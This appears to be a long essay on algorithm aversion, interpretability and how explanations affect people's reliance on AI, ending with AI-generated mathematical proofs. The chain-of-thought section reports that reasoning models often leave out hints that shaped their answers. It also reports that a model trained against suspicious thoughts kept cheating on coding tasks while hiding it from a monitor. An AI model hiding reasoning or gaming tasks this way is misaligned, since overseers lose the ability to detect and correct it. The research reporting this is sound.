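In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked about 1,200 people how well they understood a professional decision. Some rated their understanding of how a judge assesses a prisoner's risk of reoffending, how a recruiter evaluates a video interview, or how a radiologist finds disease in a scan. Others rated their understanding of an algorithm that did the same job. Half of each group gave a rating straight away, and the other half first had to describe the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know a step.

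Describing the process exposes the illusion because a vague sense of familiarity is enough to produce a high rating but not a list of steps. Someone may feel that she knows how a radiologist reads a scan until she has to write down what the radiologist looks for. These are the average ratings, from 1 (no understanding) to 7 (complete understanding):

| Who or what decides | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain |
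|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The recruiter's lead shrank less, from 1.77 to 0.80, perhaps because most people have been to a job interview and do know something about how recruiters think.

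Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a professional does much the same. To test this, they told some people that judging a prisoner's risk is easy for ordinary people and told others it is very hard. Those who heard it was easy claimed to understand the judge better (4.64, compared with 3.76), but the two groups rated their understanding of the algorithm almost the same (3.96 and 3.99). In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist claimed to understand the radiologist less well.

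The illusion also affects what people are willing to use. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports experiments on skin cancer in which people thought they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, and were more reluctant to use the algorithm as a result. A diagram of how the algorithm compares a new mole with known benign and cancerous ones made them more willing. An earlier poster by Cadario (2020) gives the figures. In one experiment, willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.61 to 5.31 on a seven-point scale, which eliminated the preference for the doctor. In a similar experiment it rose from 4.66 to 5.49, but willingness to use the doctor was still 0.58 points higher, even though people now claimed to understand the two almost equally well.

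So people resisted for some reason other than a lack of understanding. The illusion may sometimes even increase trust in the algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone who knows she would favour applicants like herself may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so trust the algorithm more.

### Fear of being treated as an average case

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that patients worry that a machine will overlook their particular characteristics and circumstances, which they called "uniqueness neglect". People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when the AI only advised a doctor who made the decision.

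The resistance also disappeared when people were choosing care for someone else. This is the most informative result, because only the patient changed. If people had simply thought AI was bad at medicine, we would expect them to reject it for other patients too.

Researchers disputed the size of the effect. In three of the experiments, people chose between two providers after learning how well each had performed. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, noticed that people preferred the AI whenever it had the better record. For skin-cancer screening, on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 a strong preference for the AI, the average was 4.64 when the AI was slightly more accurate than the doctor and 5.97 when it was much more accurate. Resistance showed up only in that people preferred a better AI to a worse doctor less strongly than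 they preferred a better doctor to a worse one.

Longoni and her co-authors replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chose among providers that varied in accuracy from 81% to 87% and in price from $20 to $60. Whether the provider was human mattered slightly more than accuracy, and both mattered far more than price. The average preference for a human was about 30 units on the researchers' scale, but individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52. If the preferences followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the participants preferred the machine.

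Uniqueness neglect fits Qin and colleagues' finding that people avoid AI for tasks that seem personal. It explains less about tasks that don't involve anyone's own case, such as the airline forecasts in Dietvorst's experiments.

### Decisions that seem to need a mind

People may also object to a machine making a moral decision at all. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked people to rate how acceptable various decision-makers were on a scale from 1 to 5. For life-and-death decisions on the road, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. For parole, a committee scored 3.42 and a computer 1.80.

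Fear of bad results doesn't fully explain this resistance. In another study, people read about a decision to operate on a child who was likely to be paralysed for life. They knew the operation had succeeded, but a computer that made the decision still scored lower (2.71) than a doctor who made it (3.43).

Bigman and Gray think people resist because they see machines as lacking a full mind. In the parole study, participants rated the computer well below the committee on its capacity to think and plan (2.73 against 3.88), and far below it on its capacity to feel (1.20 against 3.70). These ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in acceptability. But that doesn't show which came first, since someone who dislikes the idea of a parole computer may rate its mind lower for that reason. The descriptions were also slightly uneven, since participants read that the committee included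 legal and mental-health experts and that the victims' emotional testimony was important.

A more direct test gave the theory little support. Bigman and Gray played people a recording of a medical computer that either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and claimed to have them. People rated the expressive version higher for feeling (1.95 versus 1.14) but only slightly higher for acceptability (2.43 versus 2.29), a difference that could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine may have unsettled people, which cancelled out the benefit. The test was also weak, because people thought even the expressive computer had very little feeling.

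The theory also doesn't easily explain a finding by Laakasuo, discussed in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey an order out of respect for a patient's wishes. If a moral decision needs a mind, the human should have more freedom to make it.

### Machine errors that look permanent

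Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes, but kept confidence in themselves after making larger ones. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found a reason for this in seven experiments. People tend to assume that an algorithm, unlike a person, can't learn from its mistakes, so they see an error as a permanent defect. They became more willing to use an algorithm when the researchers emphasised that it could learn.

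The assumption is correct for many systems, although Reich and colleagues call it "often faulty". If the skin classifier's weights stay fixed between updates, it will misjudge the same photograph tomorrow as it did today. A doctor who reads the pathologist's report may do better next time, but the classifier can improve only if its developers collect such reports and retrain it. This explanation also covers only people who have seen or imagined an error, so it doesn't explain why Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a computer whose decision had turned out well.

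### Attachment to what makes people special

Some people may resist machines because they want certain abilities to remain human. The clearest evidence comes from art. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues report four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was stronger in people who believed more firmly that creativity is uniquely human. Millet and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias and think that AI art threatens people's belief that humans are special.

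The researchers didn't establish why believers in human creativity react this way, and all their participants came from two Western countries, as PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* points out. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond art. Probably few people see estimating someone's weight from a photograph as part of human dignity, and in Logg's experiments people relied more on advice about such estimates when they thought it came from an algorithm.

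### Which causes interpretability could remove

Of the five causes, the illusion of understanding has most to do with people's inability to follow the machine's reasoning. An interpretable model would help by giving the patient real knowledge of how the machine decides. Showing her how little she knows about how the doctor decides could also narrow the gap.

Uniqueness neglect also concerns the reasoning, specifically which facts it takes into account. Someone who can read a model can find out whether it ignores the facts that matter in her case, but this may confirm her fear. The four-line rule list for re-arrest predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested again, whatever else is true of him, so understanding it will not reassure a 19-year-old male defendant.

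Beliefs about learning fall in between. A readable model can be as fixed as an opaque one, though people can more easily see what to correct in it.

The other two causes concern what kind of agent the machine is. Even if a judge could follow every step of a parole computer's calculation, the computer wouldn't feel compassion. A full explanation of how a program painted a picture wouldn't make the picture a human achievement. People who object for these reasons may say they want transparency, but getting it is unlikely to change their minds.

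### Whether avoiding the more accurate system is a mistake

The argument that resistance is a mistake is that it leads to more errors. If the patients in the mole clinic insist on the doctor, 10 in 100 get a wrong verdict instead of 5. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that it may harm society to hold accurate but opaque algorithms to a stricter standard than less accurate people whom we only think we understand. Young replies that someone must first show that the algorithms are more accurate in hiring, health care and punishment, and that clear evidence of this would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

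People respond to evidence of accuracy, at least when they can compare. Bigman and Gray asked participants whether a doctor or a computer should decide about a child's operation. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% did. But when each participant read about only one of them, a success rate of 95% made neither the computer nor the doctor significantly more acceptable than a rate of 75%. So people can neglect accuracy when they judge humans as well as machines.

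Even someone who knows a model is more accurate can have good reasons to avoid it. One is that a model repeats its mistake in every similar case, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes. In an invented example, 1,000 suitable applicants each apply to the same ten employers. Each employer's recruiter wrongly rejects 20% of them, independently of the other recruiters. A model wrongly rejects only 10%, but if all ten employers use it, it rejects the same 100 people every time.

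The recruiters make about 2,000 wrongful rejections and the program makes 1,000. But the chance that all ten recruiters reject the same suitable applicant is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about one in ten million, so almost everyone gets at least one interview. With the program, 100 people get none. An applicant who needs only one job therefore has good reason to object to the program, although each employer would make fewer mistakes by using it. Real recruiters share some prejudices, which weakens the argument without defeating it. If they all rejected the same 5% of applicants, about 50 people would get no interviews, which is still half as many as with the program.

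The same reasoning doesn't justify avoiding the skin classifier. If a system is wrong with probability $p$, the expected number of mistakes in $n$ cases is $np$, whether or not the mistakes are correlated. Over 10,000 patients, that is 500 mistakes for the classifier and 1,000 for the doctor. The classifier's 500 might all involve the same type of mole, but a missed melanoma is no worse for one patient because the classifier missed other people's too. A patient who will get only one verdict, and who has no reason to think her mole is unusual, halves her risk of a wrong verdict by relying on the classifier. Avoiding it only because its mistakes are correlated would be a mistake. Correlation matters when people would otherwise get several independent chances, as the job applicants would, or when many simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number spread out.

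Another reason to avoid a more accurate machine is that it may fail badly in unfamiliar cases. Suppose the classifier is right for 95% of ordinary moles but only 50% of unfamiliar ones, while the doctor is right for 90% and 80%. If a share $u$ of the moles are unfamiliar, the doctor does better overall when

$$0.90 - 0.10u > 0.95 - 0.45u$$

which means that $u$ must be more than one in seven. In an ordinary clinic it probably isn't, so most patients should still prefer the classifier. But a patient with a rare skin condition may know that she belongs to the unfamiliar group. For her, the fear that a machine will ignore what is unusual about her is a sensible reading of the evidence. People who merely feel unusual can't say the same.

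Some people also worry that nobody will be held responsible for a machine's mistake. *Holding Robots Responsible* (Bigman, Waytz et al., 2019) predicts that people will blame robots more as robots become more autonomous, depending partly on how aware and intentional they seem. But blaming a robot does little for an injured patient, because a robot can't pay compensation or lose its licence. If the hospital and the manufacturer can both deny liability, a patient has a reason to prefer a doctor she could sue, even if the doctor is less accurate. A law that made the hospital or the manufacturer liable would remove that reason without any change to the model.

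These reasons can justify resistance, but the experiments don't show that they usually cause it. None of the five explanations involves people working out how errors are correlated or who would be liable. Someone may therefore be right to avoid a machine but do so for a poor reason, such as a false belief that she understands the doctor.

### What reduces resistance, and whether it improves judgement

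*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The interventions had an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations, about as large as the average aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found. Changing the setting in which people use an algorithm had an effect of 0.55, larger than that of interventions aimed at the algorithm or its users.

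The analysis measured whether aversion fell, not whether people made better decisions. Capogrosso and colleagues say the most promising approaches include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. The number of satisfied users is some evidence about a system, but users of a skin app may be satisfied because it told them not to worry. Describing a task as objective gives people no information about the system's accuracy. Both methods would probably increase the use of bad algorithms as well as good ones.

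The field test by Cadario and colleagues has the same weakness. They ran two Google adverts for a real skin-cancer app. One said that the algorithm checked whether moles were cancerous, and 3.29% of people who saw it clicked. The other added that it compared the shape, size and colour of moles with those of cancerous ones, and 6.36% clicked. The extra words nearly doubled the click rate but gave no information about how often the app was right.

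Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This false sense of understanding could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A company could exploit this by adding a "How does this work?" button, even if almost nobody pressed it.

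Some interventions improve judgement only if the information given is true. Saying that an algorithm learns from its mistakes is useful if its developers regularly retrain it, but misleading if its weights never change. Calling a service personalised is also misleading if it isn't. MIT Sloan's suggestion that organisations could try to make a task seem to need less personalisation is riskier, because patients with unusual conditions may be right to want personalisation.

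Letting a doctor make the final decision is popular. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people a choice, 64 wanted a doctor advised by a computer, 32 a doctor alone and 4 a computer alone. But the patient benefits from the advice only if the doctor uses it well.

The two interventions most likely to improve judgement are showing people the human's and the machine's success rates side by side and asking them to explain how the human decides. The comparison lets people see which decision-maker is more likely to be right, as long as the figures come from cases like theirs. Asking for an explanation corrects a false belief but doesn't show them which decision-maker is better.

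Making the model itself interpretable may not pass this test either. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

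## Whether explanations help people rely on machines correctly

A doctor who trusts a skin classifier more after reading its explanations may make better or worse decisions, depending on which outputs she now accepts. Her reliance is appropriate when she accepts a correct output or rejects a wrong one. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

Suppose a clinic has a classifier that is right about 80 moles in 100, and it adds an explanation to each verdict. These figures are invented:

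| What the doctor does | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct verdict (appropriate) | 70 | 74 |
| Rejects a correct verdict (under-reliance) | 10 | 6 |
| Accepts a wrong verdict (over-reliance) | 6 | 14 |
| Rejects a wrong verdict (appropriate) | 14 | 6 |

She now accepts 88 verdicts instead of 76, so a survey would probably find that her trust had risen. But she accepts four more correct verdicts and eight more wrong ones, so she ends up right about 80 moles instead of 84. Extra trust helps only if more of the newly accepted outputs are right than wrong.

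People using a classifier that is right 95 times in 100 could do very well by accepting every output. An explanation that merely made them defer to it would raise their accuracy, even if the explanation was nonsense. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this makes many older experiments hard to interpret. In more recent experiments, which use tasks at which people and the machine are about equally good, explanations tended to make people accept more of the machine's outputs, both right and wrong.

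### Guessing apartment prices with a readable model

Those experiments mostly tested explanations of individual outputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effect of letting people read the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Most had help from a model that added up weighted inputs.

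Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price. The versions of the model differed only in whether they used two of the facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and in whether people could see the number that multiplied each fact. People who saw the numbers in the two-fact version could tell that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

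In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments and then saw 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Participants with the clear two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than those with the opaque eight-input model, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On ordinary apartments, participants with any version of the model estimated prices more accurately than those without one, but less accurately than the model alone.

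The last two apartments were chosen to mislead people who relied on the model. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. People who could see the model's price per bathroom corrected this overestimate less than people who saw only its output. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Again, people who could see how the model worked made worse estimates than people who saw only its output, and people with no model made the best estimates.

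A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match typical American ones, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated all 12 prices before they saw any model, and being able to read the model no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, and that thinking about each apartment beforehand had prevented this. So in the fourth experiment they warned some people in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again did worse, but there was no significant difference among people who got it.

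That fits information overload but doesn't prove it, since the message also told people exactly what to look for. Either way, the harm seems to come from how the software presents a model, which designers can change. They could ask users for their own estimate first, warn them about unusual cases, or hide the numbers until users ask for them.

The lack of any benefit is harder to explain away. In the first three experiments, people followed the clear, simple model no more closely than the opaque, complicated one. The participants were members of the public on a fixed payment, and professionals might use a readable model better. Still, Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust* describes paid experiments in which interpretability made no significant difference to trust. Some participants over-trusted the AI by overshooting its estimate. Someone who put the chance of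 an event at 25% might move to 75% after learning that the AI put it at 50%.

### Store staff who tried to fix the algorithm

Professionals also had difficulty with a readable algorithm at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Its staff decide how many of each product to send to each store. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared how the staff used two algorithms, then carried out 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these shipment decisions.

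Two algorithms each supplied the recommendations for half of the decisions. One was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other used machine learning on 16 weeks of sales and on promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow. Staff accepted more recommendations from the algorithm they couldn't follow, and they also did better with it. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* reports that overruling the readable algorithm led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue, even where the two algorithms performed about equally well.

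The interviews suggest that this happened because staff who understood the formula thought they also understood what customers would buy next week. When the sales average gave a surprising number, they made up a story about what had gone wrong and corrected the number to fit. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". In the table's terms, being able to read the algorithm led to under-reliance.

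This is weaker evidence against interpretability than it looks, because the algorithms differed in other ways. The staff knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning system. DeStefano and colleagues think this reassured people who could not question its output, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from opacity alone. The machine-learning system also took holidays into account, which would have been a good reason to give it more weight.

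At Zara, another fashion retailer, clearer information had the opposite effect. Managers there often overrode a pricing tool, especially when they had too many recommendations to check. IESE Business School reports that when Zara gave managers feedback on their actual revenue, in a form that was easier to interpret, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. The feedback showed managers the results of their decisions, whereas Tapestry's staff could see how an algorithm worked but apparently learned little about when it was wrong.

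### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from a study that used mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a highlighted path to it, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

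On small mazes, seeing the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. It made no clear difference on medium mazes either, though the researchers had expected one. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and got more answers right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by costs and benefits. In a simplified version of their account, the machine is wrong with probability $q$, a correct answer is worth $B$ to the person, and checking costs her effort worth $c$. If checking always leads her to the right answer, it is worth doing when

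$$qB > c$$

In a small maze, the machine's answer is easy to check with or without a highlighted path. In a large one, tracing the route from scratch is tedious, but following a highlighted path to see whether it crosses a wall is quick. So the explanation helps when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task.

The other experiments fit this account. When the explanation gave the path in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace it step by step, and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who had no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. If the machine is wrong one time in five, $qB$ is 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a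 cent at the lower rate.

This may explain why earlier studies found no benefit. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated a meal's calories from a photograph, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they still had to estimate and add up. Researchers have also tried forcing people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. That reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected correct outputs more often.

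The highlighted path is an unusual explanation because the AI was simulated, so there was no real reasoning to describe. The path helped because it let people check the answer themselves. Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations may misdescribe the model does not apply here, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall shows that the exit is right, however the machine found it.

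The researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visibly broken path, but few explanations of medical or legal decisions show errors so clearly. A heatmap of a mole, like Rudin's maps of the husky, may look much the same whether the verdict is right or wrong, so it gives a doctor nothing to check. An explanation can reduce over-reliance only if it is easy to check, mistakes in the answer show up in it, and the person has enough at stake to look.

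### What a chain of thought leaves out

Language models explain themselves in ordinary prose. Many now write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This gives the model more room for calculation and often improves the answer. Users may see all of it, a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

Researchers test whether such text is faithful by adding something to the prompt that might influence the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* described an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet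 mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Chua and Evans ran a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). R1 acknowledged the influence of their hints 59% of the time, while an ordinary DeepSeek model without the same reasoning training did so only 7% of the time. The two figures for R1 differ so much because the result depends on the hints and the scoring. In both studies, though, a reader who relied on the text would often have missed the reason for the answer. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment explained their choices no better, but the problem matters more for models because people have proposed supervising them by reading their explanations.

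Developers propose to supervise models by reading their chain of thought, which doesn't have to be complete for this purpose. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to carry out a long, complicated plan without writing it out. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that an automated monitor caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they trained the model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

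In 2026 developers were still using such monitors and describing them as useful but fallible. As with searches inside a network, they learn more from finding signs of trouble than from finding none, particularly if training has rewarded the model for producing text without such signs.

Unlike the developer, a user with a question about her mole mainly wants to know whether the answer is right. An unfaithful explanation can still help her if it contains something she can check. If a model's output includes a five-line dose calculation, a nurse can redo the multiplication, whether or not the network computed the dose that way. But an explanation that the mole's appearance is "reassuring overall" gives neither the user nor the nurse anything to check.

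### Whether written reasoning makes people defer

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that chains of thought misinform people about how an answer came about and also lead them to see the model as a mind that could take over their own thinking. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" create this impression because they resemble the speech of someone thinking. Seeing the model as a mind wouldn't by itself make people defer to it, since they know many people whose advice they would never take. They defer if they also believe that the machine is better informed or more intelligent than they are, and so treat it as the kind of epistemic authority Zagzebski described.

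Lack and colleagues contrast a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction, because she is there when the machine stops. People rarely find out in the same way whether a chatbot's summary was accurate. The paper cites research showing that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written summaries click a link to check the source. Some of them may not care enough about the answer to check. Lack and colleagues also warn that people who attribute one good answer to a general intelligence will expect good answers on unrelated subjects, even though a program that detects pneumonia well may be poor at detecting rarer diseases.

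Lack and colleagues argue this without an experiment of their own, and they say explicitly that chains of thought don't "necessarily" increase deference. Most of the clinical studies they cite tested other kinds of explanation. In one, many participants didn't notice that two explanations prioritized opposite features, and some who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Those explanations were not chains of thought, which suggests that people can defer to a machine that doesn't sound like a person.

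In experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

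Both results support the worry about deference, but neither shows that people defer because they see a mind in the machine. A long explanation may impress people simply by looking thorough. A direct test would give everyone the same answer and the same steps, worded as a person's reflections for some and as an impersonal list for others, and measure how often each group accepted wrong answers. Bigman and Gray found that people were hardly more willing to accept a talking medical computer when it claimed to have emotions, which is weak evidence against the idea that humanlike language persuades people.

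Lack and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. They say there is no evidence that explanations of this kind lead people to reject wrong outputs, but people did reject them when they saw a path cross a wall in a large maze, and Kim's participants did so when they saw a contradiction. It would be more useful to discourage people from treating reasons as a substitute for checking, and to encourage them to ask models for sources and calculations instead of general assurances.

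### Which explanations help which people

The same explanation can mislead a patient and help a doctor. Lack and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which explanations, including some written by a language model, made lay people more likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. If an explanation says that a mole has an irregular border, both doctor and patient can look at the border, but the patient may not know how irregular a harmless mole can be, so the explanation mostly makes her feel confident. She would probably learn more from knowing how often the AI is right for patients like her.

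The doctor needs help with the case in front of her, and a full account of the model may distract her from it. The apartment experiments suggest that she should record her own diagnosis before she sees the classifier's, and that the software should warn her when a mole is unlike those in its training data. An explanation is worth adding if it directs her to something she can verify faster than she could make the diagnosis herself, so it will add little when she can judge the whole mole at a glance.

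Auditors and developers have more use for a readable model because they can study it without a patient waiting. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trap after seeing from the model's numbers that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Participants who were shown the clear model's numbers mostly failed to notice this, but they were trying to price an apartment, not to find out how the model could fail. The doctors who worried about the asthma rule were also examining a model before anyone used it. Simple models also suit people who have to work out a rule's output without a computer.

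A defendant or a rejected loan applicant has one advantage over most lay users, because he knows things about himself that the system may have wrong. If the explanation lists four prior offences and he has only two, he can see the mistake immediately and prove it from the court record. He can easily check a short, accurate list of the facts that decided his case, and it is far more useful to him than the model's weights or a well-written paragraph about its reasoning.

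## Machine-made proofs that people have checked but not understood

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to do without understanding, because a proof assistant can check every step of an argument that nobody has followed. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced proofs of two famous problems that tested this idea. In both cases experts accepted a formal theorem before they could explain why it was true.

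### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

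OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) reports a proof that a smooth outside force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that speeds up without limit. The vortex spirals inward and stretches out, and its centre shrinks and accelerates while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof within about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, then took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

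The written proof is 166 pages long. Unlike the dull formal proofs that De Millo and his co-authors expected nobody to read, it had many eager readers, but they made little progress. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the Lean code had compiled as expected and the community seemed to agree the result was correct. He also said the paper "doesn't teach us much", because it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how one idea leads to another. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to get any human understanding from the paper.

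The Lean check also couldn't settle how much the theorem matters. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI's agents answered the two that allow an outside force. Scientific American reported that this solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but not as many experts imagine it, with no outside force acting on the fluid. It isn't clear whether the method could work without one.

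OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. According to TVP World, the institute requires a solution to appear in an approved publication and to have broad acceptance among mathematicians two years later, so it couldn't make an award before late 2028. By the start of December 2026, neither the institute nor any journal appeared to have formally accepted the proof.

### Whether mathematicians want answers or understanding

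On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter about the race to solve famous problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that they called the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". In their view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which takes time and requires collaboration. They warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

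This is not an objection to believing the Navier–Stokes theorem. Like Manin, the signatories value a proof for what it teaches.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he explains that some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He belongs to the first group and didn't want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong. Mathematicians in that group have more reason to welcome a checked answer, even an unreadable one.

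Gowers's post still contains a good example of what the signatories want to protect. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. He started with the differences between successive cubes, then took the differences between those differences:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
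| First differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Second differences | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| Third differences | 6 | 6 | | | |

He noticed that $n$th powers always end in a constant row of $n!$, which for cubes is $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$. This didn't help him with Fermat, but he understood polynomials much better when he studied them later. If someone had handed him a certified answer, he might never have drawn up the table.

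A proof can be short enough to check by hand and still leave people puzzled. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses another OpenAI result, which took up a problem where his own paper had left off. He guesses that he could check all the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have thought of that approach or what else the techniques could prove.

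### How a wrong proof can become a correct one

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why the Lean check doesn't show that the 166 pages are free of mistakes. The paper is about autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean.

Their simplest example is a theorem about the polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

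The theorem states that $p(x)$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. This is true, but Bastounis and his co-authors wrote a bad proof of it. They factorised the polynomial as

$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

and claimed that neither factor is negative for the values in question. Both steps are wrong. At $x = 0$ the product is $-1$, whereas $p(0) = 1$, and $x - 1$ is negative whenever $x$ is less than 1.

They gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra and asked for it as a Lean proof. The model returned a proof that compiled, but it had found the correct factorisation:

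$$p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$$

A square is never negative, and neither is $x + 1$ when $x \geq -1$, so the theorem follows. Lean correctly accepted this proof. But someone who knew only that the "translation" had compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

The AI system drafts a formal proof and revises it until Lean confirms that it proves the formal statement. Nothing in this procedure compares the proof with the original text, so the mistake is easy to miss. If the original argument is wrong, Lean will reject a faithful translation, so the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

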